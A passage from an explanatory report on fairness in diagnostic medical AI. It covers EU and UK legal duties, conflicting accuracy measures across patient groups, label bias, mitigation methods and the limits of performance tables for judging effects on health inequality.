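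Neither duty yet applies to diagnostic tools. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the original dates, which were 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices and 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. A tool already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly.

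In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most duties for high-risk systems would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission would instead write AI requirements into device law. Until the new duties start, makers must still show under existing device law that their tools are safe and perform as intended for the patients they are meant for.

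### The UK's equality duty

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its most relevant laws govern how public bodies make decisions, whatever technology they are buying, so they apply to diagnostic AI without mentioning it.

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The protected characteristics are age, disability, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The duty binds NHS bodies in all their work and private organisations when they carry out public functions. It does not cover a company that only sells software to the NHS.

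Having due regard means considering the matter seriously before deciding, not achieving a particular outcome. The courts have nevertheless applied the duty quite strictly to AI. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a man challenged a police force that had used facial recognition on crowds. The software's maker had kept details of the training data secret for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but it held that the force had broken the equality duty by not doing enough to find out.

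The same reasoning would apply to a hospital. An NHS trust that buys an AI tool for detecting skin cancer without asking how it performs on dark skin risks breaking the law, even if the tool later proves as accurate on dark skin as on light. A vendor's refusal to provide the figures does not excuse the trust. Purchasers therefore have a legal reason to demand results by subgroup, similar to the demands Runquist recommends that US hospitals write into their contracts.

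The duty also covers access to healthcare, because advancing equality of opportunity includes considering how to reduce disadvantages that a protected group suffers and how to encourage its members to take part where few of them do. If few older people use a symptom chatbot, a health service that relies on it must also consider the older people who don't. Under the Act, compliance may involve treating some people more favourably than others, within the limits of discrimination law. HHS deleted a similar permission from its Title VI regulations.

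Anyone with a sufficient interest can ask a court to review a decision, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can also enforce the duty. If a claim succeeds, the court usually quashes the decision and the authority has to reconsider, though it may lawfully reach the same decision again.

Income and place of residence are not protected characteristics under the Equality Act. A separate part of the Act requires certain public bodies, when making strategic decisions, to have due regard to reducing unequal outcomes caused by socio-economic disadvantage. This duty has applied in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised to bring it into force in England, where it did not yet apply.

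### The NHS duty on inequalities in access

England has a health-specific duty that covers inequalities linked to income and place. Integrated care boards are the NHS bodies that plan and pay for most care in each area. Section 14Z35 of the National Health Service Act 2006 requires each board to have regard to the need to "reduce inequalities between persons with respect to their ability to access health services" and to reduce inequalities in the outcomes patients get from those services. Section 13G puts the same duty on NHS England, the national body above the boards.

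This puts the reduction demand into statute without limiting it to particular groups. A board must consider differences between rich and poor and between town and country, as well as between ethnic groups. The wording on access improved in 2022, when Parliament replaced "patients" with "persons". The text now covers people who have never reached a clinic and so are not yet patients, who are also the people accuracy testing leaves out.

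The duty is weak because a board must only "have regard to", or consider, the need to narrow the gap. The section sets no target, and a board that has properly considered the gap can decide that something else matters more. The board must explain in its annual report how it carried out the duty, and NHS England assesses how well it did so. A resident can also take the board to court, with the same limited remedy as under the equality duty.

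Hospitals have a weaker duty. When NHS trusts make decisions, they must have regard to the likely effects on people's health, the quality of services and the use of resources, including inequalities. The Secretary of State for Health must have regard to the need to reduce inequalities in the benefits that people in England get from the health service. That duty may become more important, because the government announced in March 2025 that it would abolish NHS England and move its work into the Secretary of State's department.

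### One skin-cancer tool under three regimes

In the table, "partly" means the law promotes the result but sets no maximum difference between groups. "Consider" means a body must think about the result but need not achieve it. A dash means the law does not address the demand.

| Law | Who must comply | Equal accuracy | No worsening | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 92.210 (US) | Federally funded hospitals, doctors, insurers | Partly | – | – |
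| Title VI regulations since July 2026 (US) | Federally funded bodies | Only intentional discrimination | Only intentional discrimination | – |
| HTI-1 (US) | Makers of certified record software | Disclosure only | – | – |
| FDA review (US) | Makers of medical devices | Partly | – | – |
| AI Act, Article 10 (EU, from August 2028 for devices) | Makers | Partly | – | – |
| Public sector equality duty (UK) | Public bodies | Consider | Consider | Consider, for protected groups |
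| NHS inequalities duty (England) | NHS England, integrated care boards | – | Consider | Consider |

Suppose a tool finds 90% of melanomas in patients of every skin tone, sex, age and income, but only wealthy districts buy it. The share of people with melanoma who get treatment in time rises from 70% to 80% in those districts and stays at 50% in poor ones. The gap grows from 20 to 30 percentage points, so the tool meets the equal-accuracy demand but fails the other two.

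In the United States, hospitals in wealthy districts can have a diagnostic tool that those in poor districts lack without anyone breaking the law. The maker can show the FDA excellent results for every subgroup. The wealthy districts' hospitals can use the tool on their patients without discriminating, and section 92.210 does not require hospitals in poor districts to buy it. If the poor districts also have more Black residents, HHS could treat the statistics as evidence, but it would need to show that someone intended the result, which is very unlikely when separate hospitals have separate budgets.

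The answer in the EU is the same, even after August 2028. The maker has examined its data for bias and found none that matters. The hospitals do not have to assess effects on fundamental rights, because the tool is high-risk only as a medical device. In healthcare, the Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans unjustified indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact. A patient might use the directive against a single authority that placed the tool only in districts with few ethnic minority residents, but it would not help a patient who missed out because the district was poor.

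A legal challenge would have a stronger basis in England. If a board in a poor area rejected the tool as too expensive, and its papers showed no discussion of who would lose out, a court could quash the decision. The board could then discuss the gap, conclude that the money would do more good in its diabetes clinics, and lawfully refuse again. The board in the wealthy area is harder to challenge, because its job is to plan care for its own residents, and it may have shared the tool fairly among them.

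A national decision would be the most open to challenge. If NHS England had offered to pay half the price of the tool to any board that could find the other half, it should have foreseen that the poorest boards would struggle to take part. It would have needed to consider that before launching the scheme, and perhaps to offer those boards a larger share. If each board bought the tool from its own budget, there would be no such scheme to challenge, and the gap could grow without any one body's decision causing it.

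## Equal accuracy across groups and why it is hard to achieve

The imaginary skin-cancer tool that only wealthy districts bought was equally sensitive for every group, but it could still have raised twice as many false alarms in one group as in another. The choice of measure matters because an imperfect tool usually cannot perform equally well across groups on every measure at once.

### Four measures of equal accuracy

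Researchers use four main versions of the demand:

- **Equal sensitivity.** The tool flags the same share of people with the disease in each group.
- **Equal false-positive rate.** The tool wrongly flags the same share of people without the disease in each group. The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity.
- **Equal predictive value.** The same share of flagged people have the disease in each group.
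- **Calibration by group.** Many tools give each patient a risk score. The score is calibrated by group if patients with the same score are equally likely to have the disease, whichever group they belong to.

The first two measures start from people's true condition and count the tool's mistakes. The last two start from the tool's output, which is all a patient or doctor can rely on when the result arrives.

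A fifth measure, demographic parity, is common in research on fair software. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines it as equal rates of positive predictions across groups. It suits hiring better than medicine because if diabetes, for example, is twice as common in one group, a good test should flag more people in that group.

Calibration is similar to equal predictive value, but a tool can have either one without the other. Suppose a clinic follows up everyone whose score is above 20%, and the flagged patients mostly score about 30% in one group and about 80% in the other. If the tool is calibrated, patients with the same score are equally likely to be ill whichever group they belong to, but a flagged patient in the second group is still far more likely to be ill than one in the first.

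### Why the measures conflict

The conflict became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be true. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, the program could not have had both equal error rates and equal predictive value across the two groups.

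The proof takes a few lines and applies equally to disease. Let *p* be the prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. The tool correctly flags a share *p* × sensitivity of everyone tested, and wrongly flags a share (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the first of these shares divided by their sum. Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

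If sensitivity and PPV are the same in two groups, only *p* can differ on the right-hand side, and the false-positive rate has to differ with it. Take a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a PPV of 50% in both groups, and test 1,000 people in each:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% |
| People with the disease | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 180 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 800 |
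| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 180 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 22.5% |

A healthy person in group 2 is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. A developer could insist on equal false-positive rates instead, but would then have to give up one of the other two equalities. With group 1 unchanged, these are the possible figures for group 2:

| Equal in both groups | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV |
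|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and PPV | 90% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| False-positive rate and PPV | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The last row is a bad option because the tool would miss 120 of the 200 people with the disease. A purchaser who asked for equal predictive value and equal false alarms but forgot about sensitivity could still end up with this result.

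Chouldechova cites a parallel proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that a calibrated score cannot, in general, also have equal averages across the two groups both among people with the disease and among people without it.

The conflict disappears if prevalence is equal in both groups or if the tool raises no false alarms, and it shrinks as the groups' prevalence gets closer. If the disease affected 10% of group 1 and 11% of group 2, the false-positive rates in the example would be 10% and about 11%. A maker whose tool shows a 15-point gap between two groups with nearly the same prevalence therefore cannot attribute that gap to the difference in prevalence.

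### Screening and confirming a diagnosis

The right measure depends on what happens after the test. Screening looks for disease in people who mostly feel well, and a positive result normally leads to another examination. Equal sensitivity matters most here, because the second examination can correct a false alarm, while a person whose disease is missed goes home untreated. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on missed disease because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician, who may notice the mistake, but a patient wrongly labelled healthy may get no care.

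A contract for a screening tool needs to limit false alarms in each group as well as require equal sensitivity. Otherwise, a developer could equalize sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone in the group where the tool works badly.

Equal predictive value matters most for tests that confirm a diagnosis, because treatment soon follows and a wrong positive result can lead directly to harm. Suppose a hospital operates on everyone whom a tool diagnoses with cancer, and the tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in two groups. In the first group, half of the patients referred for the test have cancer, and one operation in ten is unnecessary. In the second, a fifth have cancer, and about three operations in ten are unnecessary. A positive result therefore gives a patient in the second group less reason to agree to surgery, even though the tool's error rates are the same in both groups.

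Chouldechova's analysis of harm to defendants covers cases where a high-risk rating brings a stricter penalty, but she notes that some programmes use such ratings to decide who gets extra help. A similar distinction applies in diagnosis, where a flag in screening mostly helps the patient but a mistaken flag before an operation is closer to a penalty.

If a tool reports a probability and leaves the decision to a doctor, calibration matters as well. A doctor who reads "30% risk" will make worse decisions for one group if the true risk for patients in that group with that score is 50%.

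### Too few cases, different disease and poorer images

The identity rules out perfect equality on every measure, but most of the gaps that researchers find have more ordinary causes, some of which developers can address.

One reason equal accuracy is hard to achieve is a shortage of examples from some groups. Training adjusts a program to reduce its total error, so a group that supplies 1% of the examples has little influence on the result. In MIMIC-CXR, a large and widely used collection of chest X-rays from Boston, patients recorded as Native make up about 0.3% and patients under 20 about 2%. But having too few examples is only part of the explanation. Women make up nearly half of the same collection, yet Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that programs trained on it still miss more disease in women than in men.

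Disease can also look different in different people. In *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) give the example of skin type, which changes how a lesion looks and therefore which visual signs a diagnosis should rest on. More photographs of pale skin would do little to help a program recognise the signs on dark skin.

Poor image quality is a third cause of unequal accuracy. *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori*, a review of tools for a common stomach infection, reports that most AI for endoscopy is trained on carefully selected, high-quality images from advanced centres. Performance drops markedly in community clinics, where equipment and image quality differ. If poorer patients mostly go to community clinics, the tool will be less accurate for them, even though it would give the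 same answer for any two people with identical images. Better cameras might then reduce the gap more than any change to the software.

### Labels that record care instead of need

The most troublesome cause of unequal accuracy is faulty labels, the answers from which a program learns. Labels should record who is ill, but they often record something easier to find in a database, such as who received treatment or how much it cost.

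The best-known case concerns software that selects patients for extra care, not diagnostic software. US hospitals and insurers use such programs to decide which patients to offer dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, obtained the scores that one widely used program had given to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They compared the scores with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.

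The program did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the scheme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, which means that Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same score.

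The reason was that less money had been spent on Black patients' care, on average $1,801 a year less than for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust and discrimination. They simulated a fair version by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

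The program was fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. It was well calibrated, since Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A buyer who checked only calibration for cost would have found no problem. When the researchers trained new programs on the same records, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions. The programs were otherwise about equally good at finding patients who would need a lot of care.

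Human oversight corrected little of the bias. Doctors could see patients' records and helped decide who joined the scheme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 29.2%.

Diagnostic software has the same weakness if its labels come from past diagnoses. Suppose doctors overlooked a lung disease in many of their poorer patients. The records list those patients as healthy, the software learns to classify similar patients as healthy, and a test on the same records counts each of these misses as a correct answer. The software could score equally well for rich and poor patients while repeating the doctors' mistakes.

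One way to avoid this is to train on something other than a doctor's judgement. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but Black patients and patients with less money or education report more pain than others with the same grade. Some people wondered whether stress or another cause outside the knee was making the pain worse, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. In a study published in 2021, researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested this idea by training a program to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone. They checked it on 1,295 patients they had left out of the training.

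The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the program's predictions accounted for 43%. Much of the extra pain apparently came from something visible in the knee that the standard grade leaves out. The program did worse when the researchers removed Black, low-income or less educated patients from the training data than when they trained it on an equally large but diverse set.

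The result suggests that software trained on a better label can help detect inequality rather than cause it. Doctors consider the severity of arthritis when deciding who should have a knee replacement, so a fairer measure of severity could change who is offered one. However, the study analysed existing records and did not test whether anyone's treatment changed.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

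Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues looked for the same kind of bias in programs that read chest X-rays. They used three public collections, with a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients, and trained programs to recognise various conditions or to report "no finding". They then calculated how often the programs reported "no finding" for patients who had a recorded condition.

In the Boston collection, the programs missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and low-income patients on Medicaid. The rate was often even higher for patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the programs missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, so the programs were biased towards labelling these patients healthy rather than simply less accurate for them in every way.

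The evidence on age and sex is broader than the evidence on race and income, because only the Boston collection recorded ethnicity and insurance. One of the other two collections came from a research hospital that admits only patients with illnesses it is studying. In that collection, the programs missed more disease in men and in patients over 80. The researchers suspect that small numbers or the unusual selection of patients may partly explain this.

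The labels in the Boston data may also have affected the result. Software generated them from radiologists' reports, so they omit any disease the radiologists missed and include any mistakes the software made. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true rate of missed disease is higher than the study could measure.

The pattern may also have a less troubling cause. A program that has learned that disease is rare in young people will give them lower scores. With a single cut-off for everyone, it will then miss more of the young people who are ill and raise fewer false alarms among those who are healthy. Consistent with this explanation, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that when the programs classified patients as healthy, they were right more often for younger people than older ones, and more often for women than men. Whether the programs were unfair to younger or older people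 therefore depended on the measure used.

A missed collapsed lung still harms a 19-year-old, even though most people that age are healthy. But collecting more X-rays of young people will not close a gap that comes from using the same cut-off for every age group.

### Language models and recent image tools

Newer systems have more training data and can explain their answers in words, but their accuracy still differs between groups. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so they can recognise conditions that nobody has labelled separately. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one on the Boston X-rays. Its rate of missed disease differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, with tens of thousands of images in each group. Groups with more missed disease again tended to have fewer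 false alarms.

Results are more encouraging when a language model works with other tools. *AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease in which a language model chooses analyses based on the tests a patient has had, then combines the findings according to clinical guidelines. The system was right in 84.9% of 10,303 cases from six groups of patients. It also reduced the spread in performance between Asian, Black and white patients by 21% to 68%, and between age groups by 28% to 51%.

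A system that works when some test results are missing should be especially useful in clinics that cannot afford brain scans. But most of the cases came from research studies, and participants in the two largest averaged about 16 years of education, roughly a university degree. The narrower gaps were measured between Black and white volunteers with good access to specialists. Hou and colleagues would need a different sample to show that the system works as well for people who left school at 14 and have never visited a memory clinic.

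*Fairboard* (2026), by Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, is the most thorough recent assessment of equal accuracy. They ran 18 freely available programs that outline brain tumours on scans, which helps doctors measure and treat the tumours. They compared each program's outlines with an expert's for 576 of 648 patients from two US universities.

Differences between patients explained 31% to 72% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the measure, while differences between programs explained 4% to 22%. The type and grade of the tumour mattered a great deal, as did the extent of the later surgery. The programs did worse on patients who had only a biopsy than on those whose surgeons removed the whole visible tumour, perhaps because tumours with blurred edges are hard both for software to outline and for surgeons to remove. The programs outlined men's tumours slightly more accurately than women's,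 but the evidence for this difference was weak.

Newer programs tended to be both more accurate and more even, meaning that their accuracy varied less from patient to patient. A developer therefore does not always have to sacrifice one for the other. However, the ranking for evenness did not measure gaps between social groups, and the analysis did not include ethnicity or income. About 90% of the patients had glioblastoma, and only 55 had any other type of tumour.

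Ruffle and colleagues argue that checking one trait at a time can miss the patients for whom a program works worst. For example, a young woman with a slow-growing tumour that surgeons could only partly remove differs in several ways from the typical patient in the training data. No single trait would suggest that the program is likely to perform badly for her, but the combination might. The researchers have released their method as a free dashboard that requires no programming, so hospitals can run similar checks on other tools.

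### Training for equal performance

To make accuracy more equal across groups, developers can collect more cases from a neglected group or repeat existing ones in the training data. They can also make errors in the worst-served group count for more during training, or try to remove information about the patient's group from the program's internal calculations. Alternatively, they can leave the program unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group.

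Setting a separate cut-off for each group is the simplest method, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues explain why it is hard to use in practice. The number of cut-offs multiplies with each trait, so combining race, sex, age and insurance soon produces groups too small for a reliable estimate. Race is also partly a social category, and people may describe themselves differently at different times. Equalising both kinds of error may be possible only by making the model less accurate for the groups it serves best.

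*EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) changes the training of models that examine an image and reason about it in words. Developers commonly improve such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to each case and is rewarded for the correct ones. This favours common kinds of patient because they supply most of the cases. The standard method also learns from the differences between answers, so the model learns nothing from a case so hard that every answer is wrong.

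The training method EQPO gives more weight to cases from groups that are small or in which the model performs poorly. If one group has 100 times as many cases as another, the smaller group's share of influence over training rises from about 1% to about 9%. When records lack patients' demographic data, EQPO clusters cases by how difficult they are for the model and treats the clusters as groups. Across seven medical image datasets, it cut the largest gap between groups in F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by 42.7% compared with the standard method. Under the standard methods, the gaps grew during training.

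This is an improvement, but the only traits listed for six of the seven sets were age and sex. It provides little evidence about gaps by ethnicity and none about gaps by income.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, work on the data instead of the model. Their measure, AEquity, uses a learning curve, which shows how performance changes as the number of examples grows. If the curve for one group is still rising, more cases should help. If it has flattened at a low level, the problem is more likely to be in the labels or the images.

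Xu and colleagues object to removing information about patients' traits, because doctors rightly take age, sex and skin type into account. Their method feeds these traits into a small second network, which adjusts the main program for each patient. On one set of skin images, the method raised sensitivity by 4.1% and F1 by 4.4% over the best alternative, and patients from under-represented groups gained most.

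### Why a correction may fail at another hospital

All these methods adjust a program using data from particular places. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when such a program is used elsewhere. They trained 3,456 versions of a chest X-ray program on the Boston data, varying the condition, the trait, the correction method and the settings, then tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

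The corrections narrowed the gaps between groups within the Boston data. For example, one uncorrected program's rates of missing an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40, and several methods closed that gap with little loss of overall accuracy. But when the task was to identify X-rays with no disease, the versions with the smallest gaps in missed disease tended to have the largest gaps in calibration, as the mathematics would suggest.

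The corrections were unreliable at other sites. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of condition and trait. In five, the versions that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other sites, and in three more the relationship was weak. However, a program that was more accurate in Boston was usually more accurate elsewhere too. A buyer can therefore learn something about a tool's overall accuracy from another hospital's results, but much less about its fairness.

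A gap between groups can also appear when a program is used on X-rays from a different place. In another example, a program trained on X-rays from Stanford missed disease about equally often in women and men there. On the Boston X-rays, the rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

Equal accuracy is hard to achieve partly because prevalence varies from place to place. The tool in the worked example has a predictive value of 50% in both groups. If it were used at a second hospital, where the disease affects 10% of each group, and its sensitivity and false-positive rates stayed the same, its predictive value would still be 50% in group 1 but would fall to 31% in group 2. The same software would then no longer meet the demand for equal accuracy.

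Equal accuracy is also hard to achieve because programs pick up local patterns. Software can work out a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray, and Yang and colleagues found that programs whose internal calculations held more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups. Suppose that older patients at one hospital usually have their X-rays taken in bed, with a portable machine that blurs the image. A developer might correct for this by lowering the cut-off for flagging disease in older patients. At a hospital where all patients are X-rayed on the same good machine, the lower cut-off would only produce false alarms among older patients.

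This suggests choosing programs that contain as little information about patients' traits as possible, and Yang and colleagues found that such programs stayed fairer at new sites. Choosing the program with the smallest gap in Boston worked less well. The finding seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who want programs to use those traits, but they can both be right. Some links between a trait and a disease are biological and hold everywhere, as with sex and breast cancer, while others reflect one hospital's equipment or neighbourhood. Yang and colleagues accept that a program should keep the biological links, but a developer with data from a single hospital often cannot tell which links those are.

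Later evidence gives no reason to expect the problem to resolve itself. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that specificity fell by up to 24% when tools were tested at outside sites, although sensitivity stayed above 85% in most tests. Training on data from several centres helped. These figures combine all patients, so they do not show whether accuracy fell more for some groups than for others.

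A hospital that buys a corrected tool has to recheck the tool's accuracy for each group among its own patients, and repeat the check when its equipment or patients change. But a rural clinic may see only a handful of cases of the disease each year, too few to tell a real gap in accuracy from chance.

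## Why a performance table cannot show the effect on inequality

A hospital may recheck a tool on its own patients and find it equally accurate for every group. It then has a complete performance table, which lists the tool's accuracy on a test set, overall and by subgroup. The hospital still cannot tell whether the tool will widen or narrow the gap in care, because that depends largely on figures that no performance table contains.

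### Reach, sensitivity and follow-up

For people who have the disease, a simple formula describes the care pathway:

share who benefit = reach × sensitivity × follow-up

Reach is the share who take the test, and follow-up is the share of those flagged who receive treatment that helps. The formula leaves out false alarms and people whose disease is found another way.

Suppose a health service reaches 70% of people with a disease in the well-served group A and 35% in the badly served group B. Its current test finds 80% of the cases in both. Of the people it flags, 90% in group A and 70% in group B get effective treatment. The service can now buy one of two tools. Tool 1 is a more accurate test for the clinics that already exist. Tool 2 does equally well in group A's clinics, but also comes in a portable and less accurate version that nurses can take to places without a clinic. In these invented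 figures, each pair gives group A first:

| | Reach | Sensitivity | Follow-up | Benefit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 90% / 70% | 50.4% / 19.6% | 30.8 |
| Tool 1 | 70% / 35% | 95% / 95% | 90% / 70% | 59.9% / 23.3% | 36.6 |
| Tool 2 | 70% / 65% | 95% / 85% | 90% / 70% | 59.9% / 38.7% | 21.2 |

Sensitivity is the only one of these columns that a performance table would contain. A buyer who looked only at sensitivity would choose Tool 1, which is equally accurate in both groups and ten points more sensitive than Tool 2 in group B. But Tool 1 widens the gap by almost six points, while Tool 2 narrows it by almost ten. Group A does equally well with either tool, so choosing Tool 2 involves no levelling down.

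Tool 1 widens the gap because the rest of the pathway works better in group A. Reach multiplied by follow-up is 63% in group A and 24.5% in group B, so each extra point of sensitivity adds 0.63 points of benefit in group A and about 0.25 in group B. If reach and follow-up stay the same, sensitivity has to rise about 2.6 times as much in group B as in group A to keep the gap from growing. The relative gap doesn't change with Tool 1, as group A remains 2.6 times as likely to benefit, but Tool 2 reduces that ratio to 1.5.

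Even a perfect test would help only 24.5% of people in need in group B if it reached no more of them than before. Tool 2 could find as few as 52% of the cases it tests in group B and still help more people than Tool 1. This does not justify a poor test, because a person whose disease it misses may go home reassured and ignore later symptoms. Tool 2's advantage also depends on there being enough capacity for treatment, because it would flag about twice as many people with the disease in group B as the old test did. If specialists could not see them all and follow-up in group B fell below about 53%, the gap would be wider than before.

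Researchers have made the same point about prediction software in general. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) argue in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* that accuracy figures from past records relate to better outcomes only under certain assumptions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that fairness depends on how using a model affects people's outcomes in a particular setting, and is not an inherent property of the model.

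### People missing from the test set

In the example, 65% of the people with the disease in group B have never taken the test. No hospital has their images, so a test set compiled from hospital records cannot include them. The 80% sensitivity in group B therefore applies only to the other 35%.

A performance table can mislead most when a tool is used to reach new patients, because they may differ from the patients it was tested on. Suppose people in a poor district visit the eye clinic only when their sight is blurred. A test set from that clinic will mostly contain advanced disease, which is easier to spot. If a van then photographs the eyes of everyone in the district with diabetes, the images will show much more early disease, and the tool may miss more of it than the table suggests.

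Positive predictive value will also be lower in the van, because the van tests people whether or not they have symptoms. Suppose a tenth of people with diabetes in the district have retinopathy. Half of the people with retinopathy come to the clinic, but only a tenth of those without it do, so about 36% of the clinic's patients have the disease. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, about 83% of the people it flags at the clinic will have retinopathy, but only 50% of those it flags in a van that tests everyone with diabetes.

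Pfohl and colleagues worked out when a model's risk scores remain valid beyond the dataset used to produce them. They considered a model that makes the best possible predictions for each group. If entry into the dataset depends only on a person's group or on information the model uses, such as age, the scores are valid for the whole population. If entry depends on both the group and the disease, patients with the same score may have different risks in different groups. That could easily happen in the poor district, where people's symptoms and distance from care both affect who gets seen. Analysts cannot detect the problem from the dataset alone, so Pfohl and colleagues want them to state their assumptions about how patients entered it.

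Trials also exclude some groups of people. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined 34 registered trials of FDA-authorised AI devices. Of these, 23 took place only in the United States, and nine enrolled fewer than 100 people. Five of the 12 trials of heart devices excluded pregnant women. Some trials, particularly in neurology, excluded people who do not speak English, who often already find it harder to get care.

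### Diagnoses that depend on past care

A test set also needs a reference diagnosis for each patient, which researchers compare with the software's answer. These diagnoses can repeat doctors' past mistakes, and they can also be wrong for patients who were never tested. Chang and Sjoding (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, explain that databases often list patients without a test result as healthy. If doctors test one group less often than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's disease will go unrecorded.

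Suppose 100 people in each group have a disease and visit a hospital for some other reason. Doctors test 90 of them in group A and 60 in group B for the disease, and the records list the rest as healthy. A tool then checks everyone's scans and correctly flags 80% of the ill people in each group. This includes eight of the untested people in group A and 32 in group B, and the performance table counts all 40 as false alarms.

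The tool therefore looks worse in group B because it found people whom the doctors had missed, which is how it could do the most good. A developer who trusted the table might raise the cut-off for group B to remove the apparent false alarms, which would leave more of that group's disease undetected.

More fairness checks on the same records won't necessarily help. In *RISED*, a framework for testing medical software before use, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that standard checks could not have caught the program that used patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. They recommend comparing a tool's predictions with an independent measure of need. To be independent, the measure must not depend on who got care. For eye disease, a survey team could photograph the eyes of a random sample of residents, including people who have never visited a clinic.

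### Small subgroups

Suppose the test set includes 40 people from group B who have the disease, and the tool finds 36 of them. Its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with this result) is about 77% to 96%. The tool's true sensitivity might be slightly higher than that of Tool 1 in the example or slightly lower than that of the old test. If the tool found 360 of 400 cases, the interval would shrink to about 87% to 93%.

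Many real test sets are no bigger. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues, 2026) covers the official product information for 20 AI tools that Japan had approved for radiology by the end of 2024. Fujifilm used 36 cases to test a tool that detects lung nodules on CT scans, and 64 images, half of them normal, to test one that detects broken ribs. Splitting such samples by sex would leave too few cases in each group to learn much, and splitting them by income as well would leave almost none.

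Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, estimated how many patients a study needs to compare demographic groups fairly. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points for each sex, a study of software for detecting tuberculosis needs at least 139 men and 139 women with the disease. If one patient in ten has tuberculosis, that means about 2,800 patients in all. By their estimate, 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets may be too small to compare men with women, even though each sex makes up roughly half of the population. Measuring sensitivity as precisely for a minority that accounts for 5% of patients would require a far larger study, or one that deliberately recruited more of its members.

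Without subgroup results, an overall figure is consistent with very different results for different groups. Across 27 studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays, sensitivity averaged 84% and women made up 47% of patients. If every missed case had been a woman's, sensitivity for women would have been 66%. For a group that made up 14% of patients, the program could have missed every case and still averaged 84% overall. Walston and colleagues do not suggest that either happened, and both are very unlikely, but the published average does not rule them out.

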